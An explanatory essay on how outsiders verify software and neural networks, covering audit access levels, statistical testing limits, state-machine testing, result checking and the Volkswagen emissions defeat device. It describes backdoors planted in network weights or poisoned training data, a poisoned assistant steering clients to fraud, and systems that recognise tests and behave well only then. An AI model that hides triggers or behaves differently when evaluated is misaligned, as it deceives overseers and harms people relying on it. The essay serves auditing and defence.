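# Verifying the safety and behaviour of closed-source software, open-source software and neural networks

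## Source code, executables and model weights

Software verification means establishing what a program does and whether people can safely rely on it. Those who need to know are often outsiders, such as a hospital buying equipment, a regulator or a security researcher. They care about both accidents and sabotage. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has one definition of *software assurance* as the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental.

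How much an outsider can learn about a program depends on what its maker releases. Source code is the program text that people write and read. Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code of open-source software, while the makers of closed-source software do not publish theirs. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, do not fit this division well, because most of their behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than from text that a programmer wrote.

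### A dose calculator, from source to executable

Suppose a manufacturer sells a small device that works out how much of a drug to give, at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Every device carries a 32-bit device number, which is a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295. The calculator gives the right dose for every patient on every device except the one numbered 3141592653, where the dose comes out ten times too high. In the programming language C, the calculation could look like this:

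```c
/* Dose in milligrams: 2 mg per kg of body weight */
int dose_mg(int weight_kg, uint32_t device_number)
{
    if (device_number == 3141592653)
        return 20 * weight_kg;   /* bench test only */
    return 2 * weight_kg;
}
```

A 70 kg patient gets 140 mg, but 1,400 mg on the one bad device. The device number is the trigger, meaning a rare input or condition that makes a system behave differently from usual. The extra branch is an ordinary fault if an engineer left it in after a factory test, but a backdoor if somebody put it there to hurt a patient. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a system and that a trigger activates. The comment suggests the innocent explanation, but it could be false.

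No processor runs this text directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions, and the resulting file is the executable, or binary. For a common desktop processor the translation could come down to six instructions:

```
      cmp   esi, 0xBB40E64D
      je    L1
      lea   eax, [rdi+rdi]
      ret
L1:   imul  eax, edi, 20
      ret
```

The processor compares the second input with BB40E64D, which is 3141592653 in base 16. If they are equal, it jumps to L1 and multiplies the body weight by 20. Otherwise, it adds the body weight to itself.

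Nothing in the six lines mentions a dose, a weight, a device or a bench test. Comments disappear as soon as the compiler parses the text, as *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering lost variable names, explains, and different source texts can produce the same machine code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the information about data types is lost, that loops and conditions become bare jumps, and that a data structure may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses. A compiler can attach debugging information that preserves names and types, but this is optional, and vendors commonly ship software without it. These losses matter little in a function of six instructions, but they determine how long an analyst needs to understand a program of several million.

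Compilation keeps everything the processor will carry out. The executable must contain the comparison with BB40E64D, for example, or the overdose could not happen. But not every line of source survives. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of source-code recovery with language models, describe how optimising compilers copy small functions into the places that call them, unroll loops and delete code that cannot affect the result. An executable, together with the libraries it loads, therefore contains all of the program's behaviour but little that explains it. Working out the behaviour from the executable is called reverse engineering, and at best it produces a readable equivalent of the source. Shimane and colleagues note that an analyst cannot in general recover the original, because many source texts compile to the same instructions.

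### What "closed source" can mean

People use the phrase for three different situations. In the most familiar, the customer installs an application and so has its executable. A buyer of the dose calculator could copy the program from the device, find the odd comparison with BB40E64D and ask about it.

A customer of a remote service has no copy of the program to examine. For example, a hospital might send a patient's body weight and device number to the manufacturer's server and get back only a dose. *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, from the GNU Project, objects to such services because their users lack even the executable, which would be hard to study without source code anyway. The operator can also replace the program without sending anybody a new file.

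Some companies let selected reviewers inspect source code that is closed to the public. More than 100 agencies, representing over 40 countries and international organisations, can take part in Microsoft's *Government Security Program*, which offers read-only access through a web portal to selected source code of Windows, Office and other products. Agencies can also visit secure sites. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* page describes visits of one day to two weeks, during which reviewers search the source on a private network, compile components and compare individual executables with the ones that Microsoft ships. Reviewers get far more access than customers do, but Microsoft still selects the code and admits the reviewers. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers' findings, if they are published at all.

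### How training produces weights

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies some simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results on to a further layer that does the same again. Engineers choose the shape of the formula. They do not choose the weights, which start out as random values. The training program feeds in an example with a known answer (70 kg, some device number, 140 mg) and measures the error *E*, for instance as the square of the difference between the network's output and the right dose. It then calculates, for each weight *w*, how *E* would change if *w* were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

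*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* is the step size. After many thousands of such corrections the outputs come close to the right answers. People wrote the training program and picked the examples, but no person wrote the rule that the finished network follows from input to dose.

A network for the dose calculator could be small. With 33 inputs (the body weight and the 32 binary digits of the device number), one intermediate layer of 64 units and a single output, it would have 2,241 weights, including the constant added at each unit. If the training examples include tenfold doses for device 3141592653, the network may learn the exception along with the rule. Those examples could come from a saboteur or from a faulty hospital record. The network could also give a wrong dose for a device number that appeared in no example, since training corrects errors only on the examples it uses.

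Somebody who wanted to build the exception into a network by hand would need only one extra unit:

dose = 2*w* + max(0, 18*w* − 6000*m*)

Here *w* is the body weight, up to 300 kg, and *m* is the number of binary digits in which the device number differs from 3141592653. If even one digit differs, the bracket is negative, the second term is zero and the dose is correct. If none differs, the second term adds 18*w* and the patient gets 20 mg per kilogram. In this version, the signs of 32 weights would encode in binary the device number that triggers the fatal dose. Nothing in training favours this arrangement. Training may well spread the exception over many units that also compute other things, and the resulting file is a list of 2,241 unlabelled decimals.

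Weights are hard to read for a different reason than an executable is. The six machine instructions came from source code that a person wrote and understood, and reverse engineering tries to recover something like it. Nobody wrote a text like that for the weights. There is source code for training and running the network, but it could be identical for a network that gets every dose right. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download its weights, under licences that vary considerably. This gives them all the numbers that shape the model's behaviour but hardly any explanation of that behaviour. Interpretability research tries to provide the explanation by studying the network's internal computation.

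### Degrees of access

Assessors describe what they had to work with as a box of some colour, a habit that comes from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, carry the terms over to AI systems and add two of their own. One is outside-the-box access. The other is "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on a system indirectly but not copy its weights. Applied to programs and networks together, the four main terms are these:

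- Black-box access: the assessor can supply inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access: the assessor also sees some of the internals, for example the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access: the assessor can examine the internals in full. For a program that means the source code. For a neural network it means the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on a given input. An assessor with white-box access to a network can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further to see what comes out.
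- Outside-the-box access: the assessor gets information about how the makers built and deployed the system, such as documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

In ordinary software, the most common grey-box method is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. Ichikawa (2025), in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*, explains that a grey-box fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches and uses that record to choose further inputs, without analysing the program in depth. Someone who has an executable but not its source code also has access between black-box and white-box, because they can inspect every instruction.

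Terms for the kinds of access auditors have are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box access, which makes sense for a network because its source code describes how it was made more than what it computes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access as including the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include the training data, and they use "grey-box" for the access of a firm that runs somebody else's model and holds only its own logs, prompts and settings. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "white-box audit" alone whether the auditors saw the training data.

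Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show how access affects an investigation. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and replay the parts of the system it controls. The company that made the model can test whether someone poisoned its fine-tuning data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful answers and has to infer a cause from them, with much lower confidence. Black-box tests are still useful when auditors have more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats them as the minimum for any audit because they produce evidence about the particular system under examination.

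### What an assessor may want to establish

The claim that a system is safe is too vague to verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of AI developers partly as verifying the companies' claims about safety and security, and the same approach works for a dose calculator. The words "safe" and "unsafe" can refer to at least five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

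| Claim | Is it true of the dose calculator? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | Yes | One input that gives a wrong dose |
| Faults are rare in normal use | Yes, if device numbers are spread evenly | A large sample of realistic uses |
| No input causes harm | No | A test of every input, or a proof about the program |
| Nothing was hidden on purpose | The instructions alone cannot settle it | A search for hidden behaviour, and records of who wrote what and why |
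| This is the version that was checked | It depends on the device | A comparison of the running program with the examined one |

The existence of a fault is the easiest thing to prove. Black-box access is enough, because anyone who has the failing input can show the fault to others. Finding that input can be hard. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen point out in *DART*, a paper on automatic test generation, that a random 32-bit number has a one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of taking a branch like the one in the calculator, so random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

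The same figure makes the second claim true, because the fault is extremely rare across all devices. But it affects every patient on the ward that owns device 3141592653, so anyone making a claim about normal use has to specify whose use they mean and draw the sample from that use.

To show that no input causes harm, an assessor has to account for every input. Most programs have too many inputs to test each one, so the assessor has to reason about the code. They also need a definition of harm, because a proof that a program follows its dosing rule of 2 mg per kilogram does not show that this dose is right for infants.

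Whether anybody hid something depends on people's intentions as well as the code. The six instructions are the same whether an engineer forgot the bench test or planned a murder. A proof that no input causes harm would make the motive irrelevant, at least for the harms it covers. Without such a proof, the assessor must combine a search for triggers with outside-the-box evidence, such as the history of the branch and the factory's test records, which a determined insider may have falsified. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI developers, of which only the highest would be able to rule out materially significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

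The last claim, that the system in use is the one that was checked, can be false even when all the earlier work was sound. Two copies of an executable are easy to compare bit for bit. Linking an executable to its source code is harder and requires something like a reproducible build, a build process that gives anyone who repeats it from the same source exactly the same file. The user of a remote service has no file to compare. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that AI providers' unannounced updates can make earlier results impossible to reproduce, and they list proving which model version was running as an open problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

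## What testing from the outside can establish

An assessor with black-box access can only run a program and judge whether its outputs are right. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who argued that programmers should prove their programs correct, made the best-known remark about testing. In *On the reliability of programs*, he wrote that people can use testing "very effectively to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". People who quote this tend to omit that he was discussing a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box and that has too many possible inputs to try them all.

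### When tests can prove the absence of faults

One failing test proves that a program has a fault, but passing tests prove that it has none only if they cover every case, because each test checks only one input.

Dijkstra's example was the multiplication instruction of a computer at his university. It multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second a full test would have taken about 30,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life. But programmers write instructions for variables without knowing which values they will take, so they rely on the multiplier being right for every pair.

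Some sets of inputs are small enough to try in full. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew this, and that a tester can also narrow the claim, for instance to dates within 10,000 years of today. The dose calculator is a borderline case. If an assessor has a copy of its executable and can run it on a million inputs per second, trying all 4,294,967,296 device numbers with a body weight of 70 kg takes about 72 minutes and is certain to reveal the overdose. Repeating this for every whole number of kilograms up to 300 takes about 15 days. If the calculator runs on the manufacturer's server and the assessor can send only ten requests per second, the 72-minute test takes more than 13 years. With device numbers of 64 binary digits instead of 32, it would take over half a million years even at a million inputs per second.

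The essay mentions another shortcut, which is to divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program treats all members of a class alike, and then test one member of each. Testers do this informally all the time. Someone testing the dose calculator might assume that the device number doesn't affect the dose and so try only one. That assumption is false for this program, and the tester would have to read the program's instructions to find out. Dijkstra used his multiplier to argue that a mechanism can't be treated as a black box, because it has too many cases to test them all.

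Every test also needs a right answer to compare the output with. In *A position paper on Software Reliability*, Dijkstra describes a program's specification as a contract between the program's writer and its user, under which the writer is not to blame as long as the program meets the specification. A tester who takes the right answers from the specification can find where the program departs from it, but not mistakes in the specification itself, such as a dosing rule that is wrong for infants.

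### How much a run of passing tests shows

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so assessors usually settle for a weaker claim. In *complementary validation*, Cook (2008) recommends considering how probable an error is instead of whether one is possible. Incomplete testing cannot rule out bugs, but it can lower the estimated chance of encountering one.

A short calculation shows by how much. Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on a single use. A tester draws *n* inputs at random from real use, each independently of the others, and the program passes every time. The probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes such a run unlikely, and the conventional limit is the value of *p* at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

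(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 3/10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. A hospital that calculates 100 doses a day could therefore still get a wrong one every 33 days. Running ten times as many tests lowers the limit only tenfold. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/10,000. Repairing the fault doesn't lower it, because the repair changes the program and the engineers would have to start counting again to claim anything better.

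Doctors use the same formula. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and said it is accurate enough for series of more than 30 patients. Drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can paradoxically overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody in the trials suffered.

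The paradox comes from reading an upper limit as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to the practice because a deliberately cautious number may do damage when someone uses it in a further calculation. They propose a Bayesian alternative, in which the assessor states what they believed before the tests, combines that with the results, and reports the whole range of remaining uncertainty. The objection is fair, and it also applies to how people read the 95%. The figure means that the method would pass a worse program in fewer than 5% of test series, not that this program has a 95% probability of being good enough. To calculate the probability that it is good enough, the assessor needs some prior opinion about the program, and an outsider may have little to base one on.

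### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of uses, and the limit becomes three divided by the number of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and one for a processor on urban trains of less than one failure in a trillion. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, they write, even the airliner requirement leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

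To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, a tester must run it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows testing more than ten.

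Engineers have tried to get round this by extrapolating from the record of repairs. Each time a program fails, they fix the fault and note how long the program had run, then estimate the latest version's reliability from the way these intervals lengthen. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six repairs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

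Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves the program only slightly. In their data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

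They favour a Bayesian calculation, and it is just as discouraging. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore get nearly all of the confidence from other evidence. The maker's good record is not enough, because even if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of only 11/12 that it will succeed again, which is far from the certainty that a billion hours would require.

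Testing takes less time for programs that are used rarely and run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate is only 1.3 years. They did not think this helped with flight control, where the computer handles ten or more inputs per second in normal operation. It does help with a dose calculator, because a tester running a million tests per second needs only 50 minutes for the three billion passes that put the limit at one wrong dose in a billion.

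Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier article and found its message still valid. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to run enormous simulated tests, they wrote, but the doubt is then about whether the simulator is accurate and whether outputs are judged correctly. If a checking program misjudges one answer in a million, a billion passes are weak evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become harder to meet. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a probability of failure of no more than 10⁻⁷ each time it was called on, and the one proposed for a newer British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it.

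Standards bodies have not resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two solutions, lowering the reliability targets or no longer requiring experimental proof that software meets them, and liked neither.

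### Independent tests and representative inputs

All these figures hold only if the tests are independent and their inputs resemble those of real use. The results may not show when either condition fails.

Suppose a hospital has calculated 10,000 correct doses on 20 devices. It has tested the arithmetic for 10,000 patients but has sampled only 20 device numbers. For faults that depend on the device number, *n* is therefore 20, and the hospital can exclude only those that affect more than about 14% of all devices. Tests can also depend on each other through what the program stores. Butler and Finelli note that a flaw may corrupt a program's internal state and so affect later outputs. If a counter overflows after 30 days of continuous running, a tester who restarts the device before every test will never see that failure, however many tests they run.

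Representative inputs are hard to obtain because users differ. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a failure rate measured in one environment to predict the rate in another. For example, testing software on inputs from an adult ward would not support claims about its reliability in a children's hospital.

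In other branches of engineering, a few well-chosen tests can cover many cases because a product's behaviour varies smoothly. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that software has no such continuity, so engineers can't build in a safety margin by testing it under heavier stress than it will meet in use. Tests showing that the dose calculator is correct for devices 3141592652 and 3141592654 don't establish that it is correct for device 3141592653.

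A tester who tries a million distinct device numbers, picked at random, has about a 0.02% chance (1,000,000/4,294,967,296) of including the bad one. Otherwise, the tester sees no failure and reports, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three in a million device numbers give a wrong dose. The report is correct, since the true rate is almost 13,000 times lower than that limit, but the fault is still there. Even the 50-minute test, with three billion different random numbers, would miss it 30% of the time.

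A fault this rare will probably never hurt anybody if device numbers turn up by chance. But a saboteur who knows the trigger can send the device with that number to a chosen ward, and the failure rate measured in random tests then does not predict the rate in use. A backdoor's author can also pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, and some systems can detect that they are being tested. Statistical testing is therefore useful only for accidental faults, and only when the tester can sample from real use.

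### Programs that store information between inputs

So far the dose calculator has worked out each dose from two inputs and stored nothing afterwards. Most programs store information between inputs, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Computer scientists study this with a simple model, the finite-state machine. At any moment the machine is in one of a limited number of states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state.

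In 1956, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. One difficulty is that applying an input to learn the machine's state also changes that state. An experimenter who has only one copy of the machine and can't reset it may therefore have to choose which of two facts about its starting state to discover. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* presents Moore's experiments as a small-scale illustration of uncertainty, alongside the physics experiment in which one can detect which slit an electron passed through or record an interference pattern, but not both at once.

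A more basic difficulty is that, for any finite experiment, a different machine could always have given exactly the same outputs. For example, somebody could add a counter to the original machine and make it misbehave one step after the experiment ended. Dijkstra's remark therefore applies even when the set of inputs is small, because a device with only two buttons still accepts input sequences of any length.

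The combination lock is the standard example of a machine that is hard to test. Suppose the dosing device has four buttons, and the overdose happens only after a secret sequence of 16 presses. Each correct press moves the machine one state forward, and a wrong one sends it back towards the start. Every output is normal until the last press, so the tester cannot tell which presses were correct and has to try the combinations one by one. There are 4¹⁶ of them, which is 4,294,967,296 again. In general, a lock with *n* states and *d* possible inputs has *d*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so each added state multiplies the tester's work by *d*.

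The tester can still reach certainty if the number of states has a known limit. A machine with at most 17 states cannot contain a lock with a longer combination than 16 presses, so a tester who has tried them all knows that no such lock exists. T. S. Chow turned this idea into a general procedure, the W-method, in 1978, some years after M. P. Vasilevskii had described a similar one. It compares a real device with a specification of *n* states, on the assumption that the device has at most *k* states more than that. The tester resets the device before each test and then supplies a sequence of inputs in three parts:

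1. A sequence that takes the specified machine to one of its states, with or without one more input. Between them, the tests cover every state and every input in every state.
2. Any sequence of up to *k* further inputs, to search the extra states that the device might have.
3. A sequence from a set called W, which contains, for every two states of the specification, some inputs to which they respond differently. This part shows whether the device has ended up in the right state.

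If the assumption about *k* is true, passing all these black-box tests proves that a device never deviates from the specification, for any sequence of inputs, however long. But the number of tests grows quickly with the number of extra states allowed for. For a specification with five states and four buttons, allowing for three extra states takes at most about 7,000 tests. Ten extra states take about 117 million, and 16 take about 480 billion.

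An assessor often has no complete specification, only a property that must hold, such as "the device never gives a second dose within an hour". In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis addressed this case by combining testing with model checking, an automatic method for deciding whether a known design has a given property. Their procedure builds a model of the unknown device from its responses and checks the property on the model. If the model violates the property, the tester tries the inputs that led to the violation on the real device. If the device violates the property too, the tester has found a fault; otherwise, the tester corrects the model. If the model satisfies the property, the tester compares it with the device using a procedure like the W-method, which again takes exponential time in the worst case.

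The patent *Directly verifying a black box system* describes a search that does not use a learned model of the device. The tester tries the input sequences that would violate the property, up to a length equal to the number of states of the device times the number of states in the description of the property. The device must have a reset and must signal when it cannot accept an input. Methods in this family often find violations long before they have explored the whole device, and researchers have used them to find security holes in implementations of network protocols. However, a search that stops early without finding a violation proves no more than any other set of passing tests.

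All the complete methods need a limit on the number of states, and an assessor cannot establish one from the outside, because however much they test a system, it could still have one more state. The size of the memory sets an upper limit, but a device with one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, which is far too many to test. To justify a smaller limit, someone has to examine the design or take the manufacturer's word for it. Partial knowledge of the design helps a great deal. If the assessor knows the internals of most components and can test the unknown one separately, the effort depends on the size of that component rather than the whole system.

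### Checking results instead of programs

For some tasks, users do not need to know whether a program is reliable because they can check every result. For example, a program asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 answers 18. A user can easily check that 18 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. So the program also supplies two multipliers, 4 and −5, and the user confirms that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. This proves the answer is correct even if the program is full of bugs or was written by a saboteur.

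Computer scientists call a program that delivers such evidence with each result a certifying algorithm. The user still has to trust the checker, but it can be a few lines long and the user can write it. The user's confidence no longer depends on testing a sample of inputs, because the checker examines every result. Even if the program's author planted a trigger that causes one wrong answer in four billion, that answer will fail the check when it appears. The user still has no answer at that point, so a certifying algorithm protects against wrong results but not missing ones.

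Running a second program and comparing the answers gives less protection than it would if the programs failed independently, because people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If two programs each failed once in a million uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none, and the two programs would look independent.

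Checking a dose calculator's answer takes at least as much work as calculating the dose. A hospital could have a pharmacist repeat the calculation, or set the pump to reject anything above 600 mg, the right dose for the heaviest patient, at 300 kg. That limit would stop the 1,400 mg dose for a 70 kg patient, but it would allow 400 mg for a 20 kg child, who should get 40 mg.

Election results can be checked even when the voting software is untrusted. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that voting systems should have a property they named software independence, which means that an undetected error or change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Voting systems usually achieve this with paper ballots that voters can read before casting them. After the count, officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the machine's records.

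This check relies on sampling, but it avoids the problem of the single bad device number. Suppose the machines report 51,000 votes for one candidate and 49,000 for another. If the first candidate did not win, the machines must have switched at least 1,000 of the 100,000 votes, or 1%. By the rule of three, a random sample of 300 ballots has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Officials need no information about the software, and they draw the sample after the machines' records are fixed, so the software cannot behave correctly only for the ballots being checked. They do need a trustworthy set of paper ballots. The check fails if voters do not look at the paper or if someone can replace it before the audit. If the margin is only a few votes, officials would have to examine nearly every ballot.

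People can also check mathematical proofs without trusting their source. An AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. If the theorem is about a program, an accepted proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of. To state and prove such a theorem, someone must have the program's source code or machine instructions.

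The weak point of a proof is the statement of the theorem. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a proof shows conformance to a specification, which is not the same as correctness. Its author gives an embarrassing example of his own, a specification for a function of a few lines that turned out to be false for a list of four items. An AI model that writes both the theorem and the proof could prove something true but irrelevant, so a person has to read the theorem. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from reality. In their 2011 article, they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

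Many tasks have no check of this kind. A timetable is easy to check for clashes, but in general there is no known proof short enough to be useful that no better timetable exists. When a program judges that a patient does not need an operation, people may learn only years later, or never, whether it was right. Someone who wants to verify the summary of a 5,000-page record has to read the record. Control systems also have to act immediately, so a check that finds an error in a flight computer's rudder command a second later is little use.

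Checking a program's results also cannot reveal what else it does. The dose calculator could give the right dose for every patient on every device while sending their medical records to a stranger. To detect this, the assessor would have to look inside the program or monitor the device's network traffic, and monitoring could miss it because an attacker can have the program send nothing for months.

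## Systems that behave differently under test

Black-box tests show how a system will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way during testing as in use. Many programs receive clues about whether they are being tested. For example, a million requests to a dose calculator in one second can't come from nurses typing, and a few extra lines of code could make the calculator give correct doses at that rate but wrong ones in normal use.

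A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share *p* of real uses. It recognises a share *r* of all tests, behaves perfectly in those, and treats the remaining tests like real use. The tester then sees a failure rate *q*:

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*), so *p* = *q*/(1 − *r*)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% for *q*. If the system recognises no tests, the same limit holds for *p*. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit for *p* is 3%. Above 99.97%, the limit exceeds 100%, so the tests rule out no value of *p*. The tester cannot work out *r* from the results, because a system that recognises every test passes them all, as does one that never fails.

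### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States for years with software that recognised the official emissions test. A manufacturer there must certify that each model meets limits on several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to ground-level ozone and which researchers have linked to asthma attacks. The laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and a driver follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that the authorities publish these conditions so that independent laboratories can repeat the test fairly, but that publishing them also shows manufacturers exactly what a test looks like.

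Manufacturers have a reason to exploit that knowledge, because removing NOx has drawbacks. One device, the lean NOx trap, fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clear it. This also produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. The alternative is to inject urea into the exhaust, but the owner then has to keep refilling the urea tank.

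A small research project revealed the discrepancy. European researchers had found diesel cars exceeding their NOx limits on the road by an average factor of four to seven. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to know how American diesels performed and hired West Virginia University for $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

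*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars. The team rented two and got the third from a private owner; none came from the manufacturers. They checked each car for fault codes, fitted a portable exhaust analyser, and drove up to five routes in California. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested cars A and B on the dynamometer in its own certification laboratory. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

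| NOx in grams per kilometre | Car A (NOx trap) | Car B (urea) | Car C (urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

In the laboratory, cars A and B emitted about half the NOx limit or less. On the road, Thompson and colleagues measured car A at 15 to 35 times the limit and car B at 5 to 20 times. The Los Angeles city route is especially informative because it follows, with small changes, the streets on which engineers had based the American test cycle decades earlier. Car A emitted 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and car B about 50 times as much.

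Ordinary explanations for a gap that large were weak. When the team ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments on a European test cycle, the two NOx readings differed by about 5%. The equipment and two occupants made the cars about 10% heavier than the official test weight, which is far too little to explain the gap. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions.

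The report did not accuse anyone of cheating or name the cars. It suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its software might inject less urea so that owners could refill less often. Car C stayed close to the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in the hills, so high emissions on the road could come from poor engineering. American law also lets a car reduce its emission controls in some circumstances, for example to protect the engine from damage. A wider road study by ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, included the American results.

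WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. By then, the study had already prompted CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate and demand an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted the deception to them on 3 September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* adds that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. On 18 September, EPA issued a notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving.

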